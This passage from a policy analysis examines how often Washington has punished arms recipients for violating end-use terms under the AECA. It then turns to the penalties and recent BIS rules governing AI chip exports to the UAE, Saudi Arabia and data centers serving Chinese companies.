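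That year both chambers voted to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia, but Reagan vetoed the resolution and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. In 2019 the Senate failed to override President Trump's vetoes of the three resolutions against Gulf arms sales. Under the old rule, simple majorities would have been enough in both years, although in 2019 the administration had also bypassed the review period by declaring an emergency. Congress has never blocked a sale by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). In March 2026 the Trump administration used the emergency power again, for sales to Israel and the UAE.

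Congress has more influence during the informal review before formal notice. If a member objects at that stage by placing a *hold*, the State Department generally does not go ahead. But the hold is a custom, and the department can legally ignore it.

*Chadha* did not affect the method Congress had used against Turkey, because the embargo was an ordinary law signed by the President. Congress can still attach a similar embargo to a spending bill at any time before the weapons are delivered. It used a spending law this way for its 2007 limits on cluster munitions.

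## How often violations were punished, and what decided it

The United States sent Pakistan a private letter in 2019 and cut off nearly all of Turkey's arms in 1975. If both count as punishment, Washington looks fairly strict. If only the AECA's own penalty counts, it has apparently never punished anyone under the current law. Three thresholds help to separate these views:

- *Any material cost*: Washington withheld or delayed arms or aid, at least partly because of the suspected violation. A reprimand doesn't count.
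- *A cost lasting more than a year.*
- *Formal ineligibility*: the President or Congress determined under section 3 of the AECA that the recipient had committed a substantial violation.

The table applies them to the nine episodes in the Congressional Research Service's 2012 review, then to Pakistan's F-16s and the UAE's armored vehicles.

| Episode | What Washington withheld | Any material cost | More than a year | Formal ineligibility |
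|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1974–78 | Nearly all arms, later only some | Yes | Yes | No, but Congress passed an embargo |
| Indonesia, 1975–76 | Some new orders | Yes | No | No |
| Israel, 1976 (Entebbe) | Nothing | No | No | No (cleared) |
| Israel, 1978 (Lebanon) | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Israel, 1979 (Lebanon) | Nothing | No | No | No |
| Israel, 1981 (Iraqi reactor) | 16 aircraft | Yes | No | No |
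| Argentina, 1982 | About $6 million in spare parts | Yes | No | No |
| Israel, 1982 (Lebanon) | Cluster munitions for six years, 75 F-16s for 11 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Israel, 1985 (Tunis) | Nothing | No | No | No (cleared) |
| Pakistan, 2019 | Nothing | No | No | No |
| UAE, 2019–20 | Armored vehicles | Yes | Unclear | No (cleared) |

Of the nine episodes in the review, five (56%) led to a material penalty, and in two (22%) the penalty lasted more than a year. Adding Pakistan and the UAE raises the first count to six of eleven and leaves the second at two. The UAE's penalty may also have lasted more than a year, as Turkey's and Israel's did, because the inquiry into its vehicles took that long, but CNN did not report when the hold on deliveries began.

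Treating an episode as unpunished is a little odd when the administration decided that the recipient had done nothing wrong, as it did after the Entebbe and Tunis raids. The United States penalized the recipient in six of the other nine episodes.

However, the definition of a material cost is broad. It covers Indonesia, which still received new offers during its supposed hold, and Israel, which could make its own cluster shells. If the cost had to be large enough to weaken the recipient's armed forces, only Turkey's would qualify.

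Turkey's embargo had much the same effect as ineligibility, but Congress imposed it through separate laws before the current procedure existed. Neither the President nor Congress had made a finding under that procedure by the time of the 2012 review, and neither appears to have made one since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Sales and Human Rights* (2025) explains the penalty but names no country subject to it. That is weak evidence by itself, since the overview doesn't say there have been none. But a finding would have been hard to keep secret, because the President must report it to Congress in writing and the country then loses all American credit for arms.

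### Three violations reported since 2019

The outcomes in GAO's 2025 audit are much less dramatic than those in the famous cases, because the audit starts from the incidents that officials recorded. From January 2019 to February 2025, the State Department told Congress about three violations, roughly 2% of the more than 150 incidents it knew of. It judged all three nonsubstantial, which ruled out ineligibility.

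One of the three was the security violation that probably concerned Pakistan. The other two occurred in a single country, where an "adversarial nonstate actor" was operating American vehicles. GAO also describes a transfer violation, apparently one of these two, after which the department paused security assistance to the partner and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. The UAE is therefore unlikely to have made either of the reported transfers, because it buys its American weapons rather than receiving them as aid.

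The pause is the only material penalty GAO describes. The department reported 2% of incidents to Congress, and less than 1% led to a visible penalty for a partner.

The department may well have been required to send Congress more reports than it did. The AECA requires one for every confirmed unauthorized transfer, however small, yet officials could not confirm that they had reported five apparently unauthorized transfers listed in the Pentagon's tracker. Some entries noted that an incident might have led to the loss of dozens of sensitive items. In one of the vehicle cases, the department took 30 weeks to reach a determination and inform Congress, although the law requires it to report a transfer immediately.

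An open inquiry does not seem to prevent new sales either. US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 partners in GAO's selected cases while the inquiries were open. GAO does not break this figure down, so one or two large customers could account for most of it, and some of the incidents may have been too minor to justify delaying a sale. Inquiries can also last for years, which gives sales time to add up.

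Officials may instead have approved sales without knowing about the incidents, which would be more worrying. Before a government-to-government sale, the US embassy must assess whether the partner can use the weapons as intended and protect sensitive technology. Embassy staff can hardly consider past violations if the State Department hasn't told them what it found.

### Why the true rate is unknown

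The cases from the Congressional Research Service and GAO are far from enough to calculate what share of all violations by recipients Washington punished.

The older cases probably make punishment look too common. The Congressional Research Service called its examples "illustrative", and a violation is more likely to become well known if Washington responds to it. The 2012 review leaves out Israel's use of cluster munitions in 2006, for instance, which brought no penalty. It also predates the restrictions on offensive arms for Saudi Arabia from 2021 to 2024 and on heavy bombs for Israel in 2024. Adding all three hardly changes the result. Eight of the fourteen episodes then brought a material penalty, and three brought one that lasted more than a year. But the two later restrictions did not rest on a finding that anyone had broken an arms agreement, so counting them as punishment is generous.

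GAO's data have the opposite problem, because the tracker covers everything from storage faults to an anti-tank missile in an adversary's hands. A problem with a door lock would not justify suspending arms deliveries. The tracker also includes incidents that turned out not to be violations, and losing a weapon in combat usually doesn't breach the terms.

Dividing the three violations by only the 32 closed cases with clear findings in the tracker gives a somewhat higher figure, about 9%. This is a rough comparison because the department had failed to enter its findings for two confirmed violations, so the three may not all be among the 32.

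Undetected violations, especially the misuse that Golden Sentry rarely catches, pull the true rate down.

Counting quiet penalties would raise the punishment rate. Officials can leave a license application unanswered or blame "technical delays", as Kissinger proposed to do with Turkey in 1974. Neither set of cases would include a partner that waited an extra six months for spare parts without being told why. A confirmed violation can also bring more inspections. DSCA told GAO that it considers past violations when it chooses which countries to visit, and embassy officers are supposed to take precautions against a repeat.

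A serious violation that becomes public has perhaps an even chance of bringing a temporary material penalty. Such penalties are rare for ordinary incidents in an embassy's files. The absence of formal findings is the best supported of these results.

### What decided the response

Eleven episodes are too few to show which of several plausible explanations is right, particularly when six involve Israel and most of the explanations overlap. A valuable partner, for example, also tends to be a large customer with supporters in Congress. The exceptions are still informative.

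**Strategic value.** A recipient's strategic value does not reliably explain whether it was punished. Washington avoided the formal penalty in 1982, when it needed Israel's agreement in Lebanon, and in 2019, when it wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to China. But nearly every government with a large American arsenal is valuable to Washington in some way, and Turkey received the heaviest penalty even though it was a NATO ally that hosted American surveillance stations.

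A recipient's value to the United States better explains the size of the penalty when a president chose it. Presidents chose the response in four of the five episodes in the 2012 review that led to a penalty, and they usually withheld something the recipient could manage without. The delayed sale of F-16s to Israel was the main exception. A recipient's value can also fall quickly, as Argentina's did after Haig's mediation over the Falklands failed.

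Critics have made the same complaint about the Leahy laws, which bar American assistance to any foreign security unit when there is credible information that it has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture. Blaha (2026), in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception”*, argues that the State Department has failed to apply this rule to Israel. If so, a partner's standing can weaken enforcement even when the penalty would fall on individual units, which is far milder than cutting off a whole country. The Leahy laws would not cover a rich customer buying with its own money, because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, officials apply them only to support that the United States pays for.

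The victims' connections to Washington are a better guide to whether a violation was punished than the number of victims, which predicts very little. Tens of thousands of people died in East Timor while Indonesia kept receiving equipment. Turkey's invasion, however, angered Greek Americans, Argentina had attacked a close ally, and Israel's work on Chinese drones in 2005 might have endangered American forces. The paused aid in GAO's audit also fits this pattern, because the group that had the vehicles was an adversary.

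Pakistan is harder to fit, since the risk that China would learn about American jets brought only a letter.

The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the AECA nor the Foreign Assistance Act explicitly requires recipients to obey international humanitarian law. Harm to civilians therefore also carries less legal weight than one might expect.

Publicity preceded some punishments but did not guarantee them. Reporters found the UAE's vehicles in Yemen, and the hold on deliveries followed. Press reports also preceded the cluster munitions ban of 1982. Israel's use of cluster munitions in 2006 was widely reported too, but brought no ban. American officials thought Israel had probably broken its terms, according to JTA's *Israel not likely to face sanction for breaching cluster bomb pact*. In public, State Department spokesman Sean McCormack said only that "there may likely could have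 been some violations".

The effect of publicity is also hard to test, because a secret penalty for a secret violation would be missing from any list of known cases. GAO's unnamed partner may have lost its aid with little public notice. Publicity probably makes it harder for an administration to do nothing but has little effect on how severe its response is.

**Pressure from Congress** best explains the embargo on Turkey, since President Ford opposed it throughout. It also helps explain why Israel canceled its sale of radar aircraft to China in 2000, after members of Congress threatened Israel's aid.

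Most of the other penalties did not come from Congress, though, and a veto can block Congress, as happened over Gulf arms sales in 2019. Pressure from Congress seems close to necessary for a severe penalty that the President opposes, but it works only when members can override a veto or attach the penalty to a bill the President needs.

Officials often oppose a cutoff by arguing that another country will make the sale. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made this argument about Argentina after France had resumed deliveries. Pakistan could turn to China for fighters. The Pentagon was willing to press Israel hard when Israel had no substitute for the F-35.

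However, administrations were not always willing to use the leverage they had over recipients that lacked alternative suppliers. Indonesia was short of ammunition in 1976, yet the Ford administration soon resumed normal supplies.

**Money at stake.** Washington has preferred cheap penalties. Argentina's suspension affected about $6 million in orders, and the paused aid that GAO reported was worth "millions", while officials approved $46 billion in sales to partners under investigation. But lost export revenue explains little in the older cases. American aid paid for much of what Israel and Turkey received, so withholding it cost manufacturers some business without losing the United States a paying foreign customer.

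Commercial interests are a more plausible explanation in the Gulf, where governments pay for their own weapons. The hold on the UAE ended with approval of a $556 million sale, and one official said that Trump wanted it done. But the Biden administration restricted bombs for Saudi Arabia, one of the American arms industry's best customers, for more than three years.

The cases suggest that publicity or pressure from Congress often determines whether Washington responds visibly, while the partner's value limits how strongly it responds. Washington went beyond that limit with Turkey because Congress took the decision away from the President, and with Israel in 2005 because the Pentagon had come to see Israel's arms trade with China as a threat to American forces.

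### How often arms supplies buy compliance

An administration has more reason to punish a violation if it expects the recipient to give way. Political scientists have tested whether recipients do so in many more cases, but their studies cover foreign policy in general rather than end-use terms.

Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 attempts by the United States between 1950 and 1992 to use arms supplies to change a recipient's behavior. He recorded whether each attempt succeeded and tested 16 factors that might have affected the outcome, using logit analysis, a statistical method for outcomes with two possible values.

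Sislin counted 80 of the attempts (42%) as successes. The Cato Institute's *Risky Business*, which argues for fewer arms sales, objects that 30 of those successes were transactions. In 20 the United States traded arms for access to military bases, in five it traded them for raw materials, and in five it encouraged countries to buy more American weapons. Cato puts the success rate at 31% when those 30 cases are excluded.

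Cato's rate of 31% is probably too low. It corresponds to 50 successes in 161 attempts, so Cato subtracted the successful purchases from the total but left in any attempted purchase that failed. A fair comparison would remove both. Cato's criticism that Sislin looked only at immediate results is stronger, since a recipient can comply for a few months and then go back to what it was doing. Israel's repeated use of cluster munitions after apologies and assurances is an example.

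Sislin found that attempts were more likely to succeed under these conditions:

- The United States used promises or rewards.
- It was trying to change the recipient's foreign policy.
- The recipient had a civilian government.
- The United States supplied a larger share of the recipient's arms.
- The attempt took place in the first half of the Cold War, when American power was generally greater.

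The result on rewards is discouraging for enforcement, which relies on threats and penalties. But governments may offer rewards to partners who are nearly willing and save threats for the stubborn ones, so the result doesn't prove that threats work badly. The result on supply share fits Israel's retreat in 2005, but Turkey's refusal to leave Cyprus shows that it is only a tendency.

### Whether defiance costs recipients their aid

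A different line of research asks whether Washington actually withdraws support from partners that defy it. Patricia Sullivan, Brock Tessman and Xiaojun Li studied military aid from 1990 to 2004 and compared three theories:

- *Arms for influence*: more aid brings more cooperation, and Washington cuts aid to governments that don't cooperate.
- *Lonely superpower*: governments that depend on American aid defy Washington to avoid looking like puppets.
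- *Reverse leverage*: Washington gives the most aid to governments it needs, so they can afford to ignore its wishes.

Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang for the Buck*, an earlier version of the study, measured cooperation using events data, which record how governments act toward one another. Aid and cooperation can each affect the other, and Washington chooses who gets aid, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. Some of the paper's models therefore estimate both effects at once, and others correct for how Washington selects recipients.

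Sullivan's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?* mostly supports reverse leverage. Governments that received military aid cooperated less with the United States than governments that received none. Some recipients became more cooperative as their aid increased, but formal allies were less likely to do so. Washington did not punish defiance by cutting aid. It often increased aid after cooperation fell and reduced it after cooperation rose.

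This closely resembles Pakistan's experience after 2019, when a reprimand preceded more than $1 billion in proposed support for its F-16s. But the pattern has another possible explanation. When a crisis makes a country important, Washington may both send it more aid and demand more of it, so the country can look less cooperative without having changed its behavior. The study also covered aid rather than cash sales, and a country such as the UAE may have leverage over Washington for different reasons, including the money it spends.

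The Reagan administration came closer to testing this directly. In 1986 it began tracking how aid recipients voted at the United Nations, and in 1987 and 1988 it cut aid in roughly 20 cases to countries it considered insufficiently supportive. The Cato Institute cites an analysis that found no link between these cuts and later votes. A UN vote is a small demand, so one might have expected the pressure to work better than it would against an invasion.

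### Why suppliers hesitate and recipients hold out

Washington may also hold back from punishing violations because it worries about its reputation. Spindel (2023), in *Arms for influence*, uses American archives to argue that weaker partners can pressure Washington by complaining of mistreatment, which she calls "loyalty coercion". The complaint works if American officials believe other allies are watching and will judge how reliable the United States is. Washington may then send weapons to show it is still a good ally. Spindel finds that Taiwan used this tactic successfully during the Cold War, while Pakistan tried and failed.

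She argues that a partner needs a good record for its complaints to be convincing, so a government that has just broken its promises should have a weak case against enforcement. The cluster munitions cases do not fit this very well. By 2006 Israel had a longer history of disputed use in Lebanon than it had in 1982, yet the American response was weaker. Perhaps officials judged Israel's loyalty by the whole relationship rather than by how it had used one weapon.

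*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, concludes that two things shape how a recipient responds to a cutoff: whether it has another source for the weapons it needs, and whether it believes the supplier is committed to its security. The dissertation examines Iraq from 1958 to 1982 and Pakistan from 1947 to 1981, using documents from six supplier countries. A recipient may give in, bargain, endure the shortage or find new suppliers. Israel gave in over the Chinese drones. Turkey endured the embargo while buying what it could in Europe, and it used the American surveillance stations to bargain.

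Finding a new supplier can be harder than officials suggest when they argue against a suspension. An air force that flies American jets, for example, cannot simply order Chinese spare parts for them. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* challenges the officials' argument by examining how two recipients changed their purchases and alignments after the United States suspended or curtailed transfers. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and the brief proposes further work with global arms transfer data.

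This kind of dependence is central to the best recent case for withholding weapons. Biden stopped selling Saudi Arabia offensive arms in February 2021, and by 2024 the Saudis had nearly ended their air campaign in Yemen. The Washington Institute's *How the U.S. Used Arms Sales to Shift Saudi Behavior* describes the ban as one of the causes of that change. Saudi Arabia's F-15s and air defenses needed constant American support, and several European suppliers had imposed bans of their own. The Saudis also wanted a defense treaty with Washington, which gave them a reason to protect the relationship.

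The Washington Institute warns that the approach will work less well on governments that have money and several arms suppliers and want to keep their options open with China and Russia.

The Saudis had also outlasted Obama's 2016 suspension of cluster and precision-guided munitions, which Trump lifted soon after taking office. A president can usually lift a suspension as easily as a predecessor imposed it, so a recipient that expects a friendlier administration has good reason to wait.

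## The penalties behind AI chip export terms and how they have been used

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. US law does not treat the chips as weapons, so the AECA's terms and penalties do not apply to them. A government that buys F-16s signs a letter of offer and is responsible for the jets. When an Emirati or Saudi company buys Nvidia chips, most of the legal duties fall on the companies that ship the chips, own them or run the data center. The host government may also make promises in a diplomatic agreement, but BIS has no formal procedure for ruling that a government has broken them.

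### Who has to comply

BIS's rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A company may need a license to export it, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a foreign country to a new user or for a new use. The rules therefore bind foreign companies that never signed an agreement with the U.S. government.

| Party | Main duty | What Washington can do |
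|---|---|---|
| Exporter, such as a chip or server maker | Get any license it needs and check who will use the chips | Fine it, prosecute it or ban it from exporting |
| Foreign buyer | Keep to the conditions of its license or approval, and get permission before passing chips on | Cut off its supply, or prosecute people it can reach |
| Data center operator | Since November 2026, get a license before supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries | Refuse it more chips, fine it or prosecute it |
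| Host government | Keep the promises in its agreement with Washington | Refuse licenses, or lower the country's status under the export rules |

Some of these duties depend on what a company knows. BIS counts "reason to know" as knowledge, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). An exporter therefore can't protect itself by not asking an obvious question about its customer.

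### The available penalties

BIS and the Justice Department can do the following:

- BIS can refuse a license or revoke one it has already granted, without showing that anyone broke a rule.
- It can withdraw an approval that lets a buyer receive chips without a license.
- It can put a foreign company on the *Entity List*. Suppliers then need a license to send the company American items, and BIS usually refuses.
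- It can issue a *denial order*, which bars a company from any transaction that involves items under BIS's rules. A temporary order lasts 180 days, and BIS can renew it.
- It can fine a company roughly $375,000 for each violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.
- The Justice Department can prosecute willful violations. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation.

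Fines and prison sentences are of little use against a company with no assets or staff that American courts can reach. Cutting off supply works wherever the company is, as long as it still needs American technology.

In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE because it had lied about disciplining employees involved in illegal sales to Iran. ZTE depended on American components and stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then reopened the case as part of his dealings with Beijing, announcing that he was working with China's president to get the company "back into business". BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

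BIS has also suspended a rule for diplomatic reasons. In September 2025 it extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It then suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce with China and did not depend on any of the companies improving their conduct.

### License-free chips for the UAE

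In October 2023 BIS extended its chip restrictions to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and several other countries. It had seen Chinese companies using third countries to get restricted items, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls on Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). In July 2026 BIS waived the license requirement for the Emirati government and for G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

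The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on July 10. It removed the UAE from the country groups that BIS monitors because of concerns about missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and placed it in Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Approved Emirati recipients can now get many other sensitive items, including some military ones, under the Strategic Trade Authorization exception. The State Department has not made a similar change to its own arms export rules, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

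Countries in group A:5 can normally receive AI chips without a license. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted three sets of recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

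The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user of the chips are on the list. If G42 resold chips to an unlisted Emirati company, it would need a license.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 and Core42 can buy, and no security standards or reporting duties specific to them. They remain subject to BIS's general restrictions on end users and end uses. For example, they would still need a license to transfer chips to a company headquartered in China. Covington adds that a license may also be needed if a supplier knows the chips will train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

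G42 had accepted stricter terms before. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized it to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips on the condition that it meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. Those conditions presumably still cover chips bought under that license. Whether anything similar covers the license-free chips depends on agreements outside the rule, such as the AI cooperation framework the two governments signed in May 2025.

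In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS justified the change by citing the military partnership, including Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also described the UAE as committed to stopping anyone from diverting or misusing sensitive American technology. It did not discuss Emirati conduct in Yemen. The UAE reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

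The rule included a single sentence on MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX still needs a license to get chips, but BIS said it intended to favorably review license applications involving the firm. MGX had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the national security risks.

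Other companies in the UAE can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Pentagon, which normally helps review sensitive export licenses, has no assigned role in that decision.

The rule has no procedure for removing a company from the list for misusing its chips. BIS could still remove one quickly by amending the list, because the Export Control Reform Act lets it change its rules without advance notice or public comment. The July rule took effect the day BIS announced it.

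### The April 2027 deadline

G42 and Core42 have license-free access only until April 6, 2027. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that they will have to apply to keep their approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then.

The note attached to the list is stricter. Under it, the authorization expires automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, even if the companies have become American. Covington and other law firms combine the two passages and describe the approval as expiring unless the companies become American. G42 would be safer with a notice from BIS even if it became American in time.

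*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the Federal Register text has April 6 in both places where it gives the date. The two dates probably come from counting the same 270-day period from different days. April 6 is 270 days after the rule took effect on July 10, and April 10 is 270 days after its publication on July 14.

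BIS did not define "U.S. companies". Depending on the definition, a company could qualify by being incorporated in Delaware, having its headquarters in the United States or being majority-owned by Americans. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported that in September G42 was in preliminary talks to bring in an American company as majority shareholder or create a new entity in the United States, but had made no final decision (东方财富网, 2026).

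The corporate form G42 chooses would affect enforcement. If an American company controlled G42, US courts could reach the owner's assets and executives, and fines would become a serious threat. But if G42 created an American shell company and the same managers in Abu Dhabi kept running the data centers, the US government would gain much less enforcement power.

### Humain's unpublished license terms

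Saudi Arabia has received no comparable exemption. Humain, the AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, relies on licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized it to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips, the same quantity as G42, and described the security and reporting conditions for both companies in the same words.

The license and its conditions are not public, so outsiders do not know what Humain must report, whether American inspectors may enter its data centers, which customers it may serve or what would cause BIS to revoke the license. Humain's chief executive has said that the company won't buy equipment from Huawei, but that does not show that the license forbids it. Under US law, license information is generally confidential unless the Commerce Department decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

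This secrecy makes Humain's compliance harder for outsiders to judge than a weapons buyer's. DSCA publishes the standard terms of a letter of offer, so a reporter who finds a militia with an American vehicle can tell that something may be wrong. But if reporters found a Chinese company renting Humain's chips, they might not know whether the license allowed it.

BIS still has more direct leverage over Humain than over G42, at least until April. Humain needs another license to buy chips beyond its authorized quantity, and BIS can refuse that license without accusing Humain of wrongdoing.

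### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

A Chinese company can use AI chips without possessing them by renting computing power over the internet from a data center in another country. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but it did not order legitimate data center operators to stop their existing activities.

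BIS partly closed this gap in November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It does not declare remote access to be an export.

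The restriction reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) depends on where the customer is based, not where the data center is. A typical target is a data center in Abu Dhabi that serves a Beijing company. The article instead describes the restriction as covering data centers in embargoed countries.

The rule also applies when a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. In that case, the owner or operator must get a license. This is true even if the operator was not a party to the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

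The new control applies to G42. BIS placed it among its general restrictions on end uses, and the July rule confirms that approved companies must still obey those restrictions. G42 can therefore buy chips without a license, but it needs one to use them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

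- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,830 TPP for each H100
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the calculation, but BIS does not count that shortcut. Reaching the threshold takes fewer chips if they are newer. About 330 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough.

A single H100 is well above the 4,800 TPP at which BIS's strictest chip category begins, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The November rule therefore lets a data center rent a Chinese company hundreds of chips that nobody could ship to it without a license. But 760 H100s is a small cluster for leading AI developers, who train models on tens of thousands of chips or more. It would have only about 2% of the computing power of Humain's authorized purchase even if Humain's chips were no faster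 than H100s.

BIS adds together the computing done at sites that share resources and work as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work among them. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that online shops use to suggest products. BIS reviews license applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies outright.

### The 90-day period and the five countries

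Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to the affected companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date of November 19, 2026, to obtain a license, or until February 17, 2027. Those that continue without a license "face future export restrictions". BIS can deny an operator new chips this way, but the operator keeps the chips it already has.

Some operators may also face penalties for earlier remote access arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of those arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a reasonable defense if BIS tried to penalize it for what it did before November.

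The rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

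BIS also addressed governments directly. It said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and listed possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new license requirements for chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

These are threats against governments for what companies in their territory do. BIS did not define toleration, so it could apply the word to a government that ignored repeated warnings or to one that lacked inspectors. It also did not make any penalty automatic.

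The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the BIS announcement (2026). Agencies seldom disclaim their own regulations so openly. BIS officials may have disagreed with the rule or only wanted to make clear who was responsible for it, but they must now enforce it.

### Company settlements

Several American companies have paid large penalties for breaking export rules on other technology.

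| Year | Company | What it supplied | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2023 | Seagate | Hard drives to Huawei | $300 million |
| 2025 | Cadence Design Systems | Chip design software and hardware to a Chinese military university | About $140 million |
| 2026 | Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker | About $252 million |

BIS is willing to fine major American companies. Seagate sold Huawei more than seven million drives after its competitors had stopped, and BIS said the fine was more than double the profit it estimated Seagate had made. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

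All three cases concerned sales to Chinese organizations that BIS had already restricted. None tested how BIS would treat a company in a friendly country that received chips legally and then let an unauthorized customer use them.

### Smuggling prosecutions

Criminal cases over AI chips have mostly concerned brokers and small trading companies. Smugglers typically hide the real buyer's identity and send the goods through a third country. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In December it announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million in H100 and H200 chips.

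A larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. Prosecutors alleged that the scheme involved selling about $2.5 billion in servers to a company in Southeast Asia and that some of those servers went on to China. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

Prosecution can work well against people in the United States, but it is harder to use against buyers in China, who are unlikely to face an American court. Seizing one shipment also does not recover earlier ones.

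The government has also changed the rules while prosecuting people for breaking them. On December 8, 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Texas case, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review. Selling them to China without a license remained a crime, but prosecutors may find it harder to persuade a jury that a chip is too dangerous to sell there when the government licenses some of those sales.

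### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business and became a large buyer of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the chip rules. Singapore's police said they were also investigating. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

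More than a year later, the inquiry had led to no publicly known penalty. In November 2026, Johnson reported that U.S. policymakers were examining whether Alice Huang, who is associated with the company, might be working for the Chinese government. Johnson cited reports that Huang had helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

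Megaspeed might have served Chinese customers by sending them chips or by renting them computing power from a data center outside China. Sending the chips without a license would have been illegal at any point, but the rentals were generally lawful under BIS's earlier opinions. Investigators therefore have to establish where the chips are and who owns the companies that use them. The November rule covers large rentals from now on, but a prosecutor could not apply it to rentals that ended before it existed.

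### The inspectors

BIS has few people to check what happens to chips overseas. In 2025 it had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. These officers inspect foreign buyers in person, and chips are only part of their work. Congress raised the agency's budget by 23%, from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026.

BIS can monitor exports to the UAE better than exports to most countries because it keeps an export control officer there. But when a sale doesn't need a license, BIS no longer learns from an application, before the shipment leaves, who will receive it and why. BIS estimated that the July rule would save companies about 50 applications a year. That is a small number for the agency, but a single license can cover tens of thousands of chips.

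Enforcing the November rule will also require different skills. An inspector can count servers in a building, but that won't show whether a customer in another country is controlled from Beijing. BIS expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It therefore relies heavily on companies that lose business when they find a problem.

### Proposals to track chips

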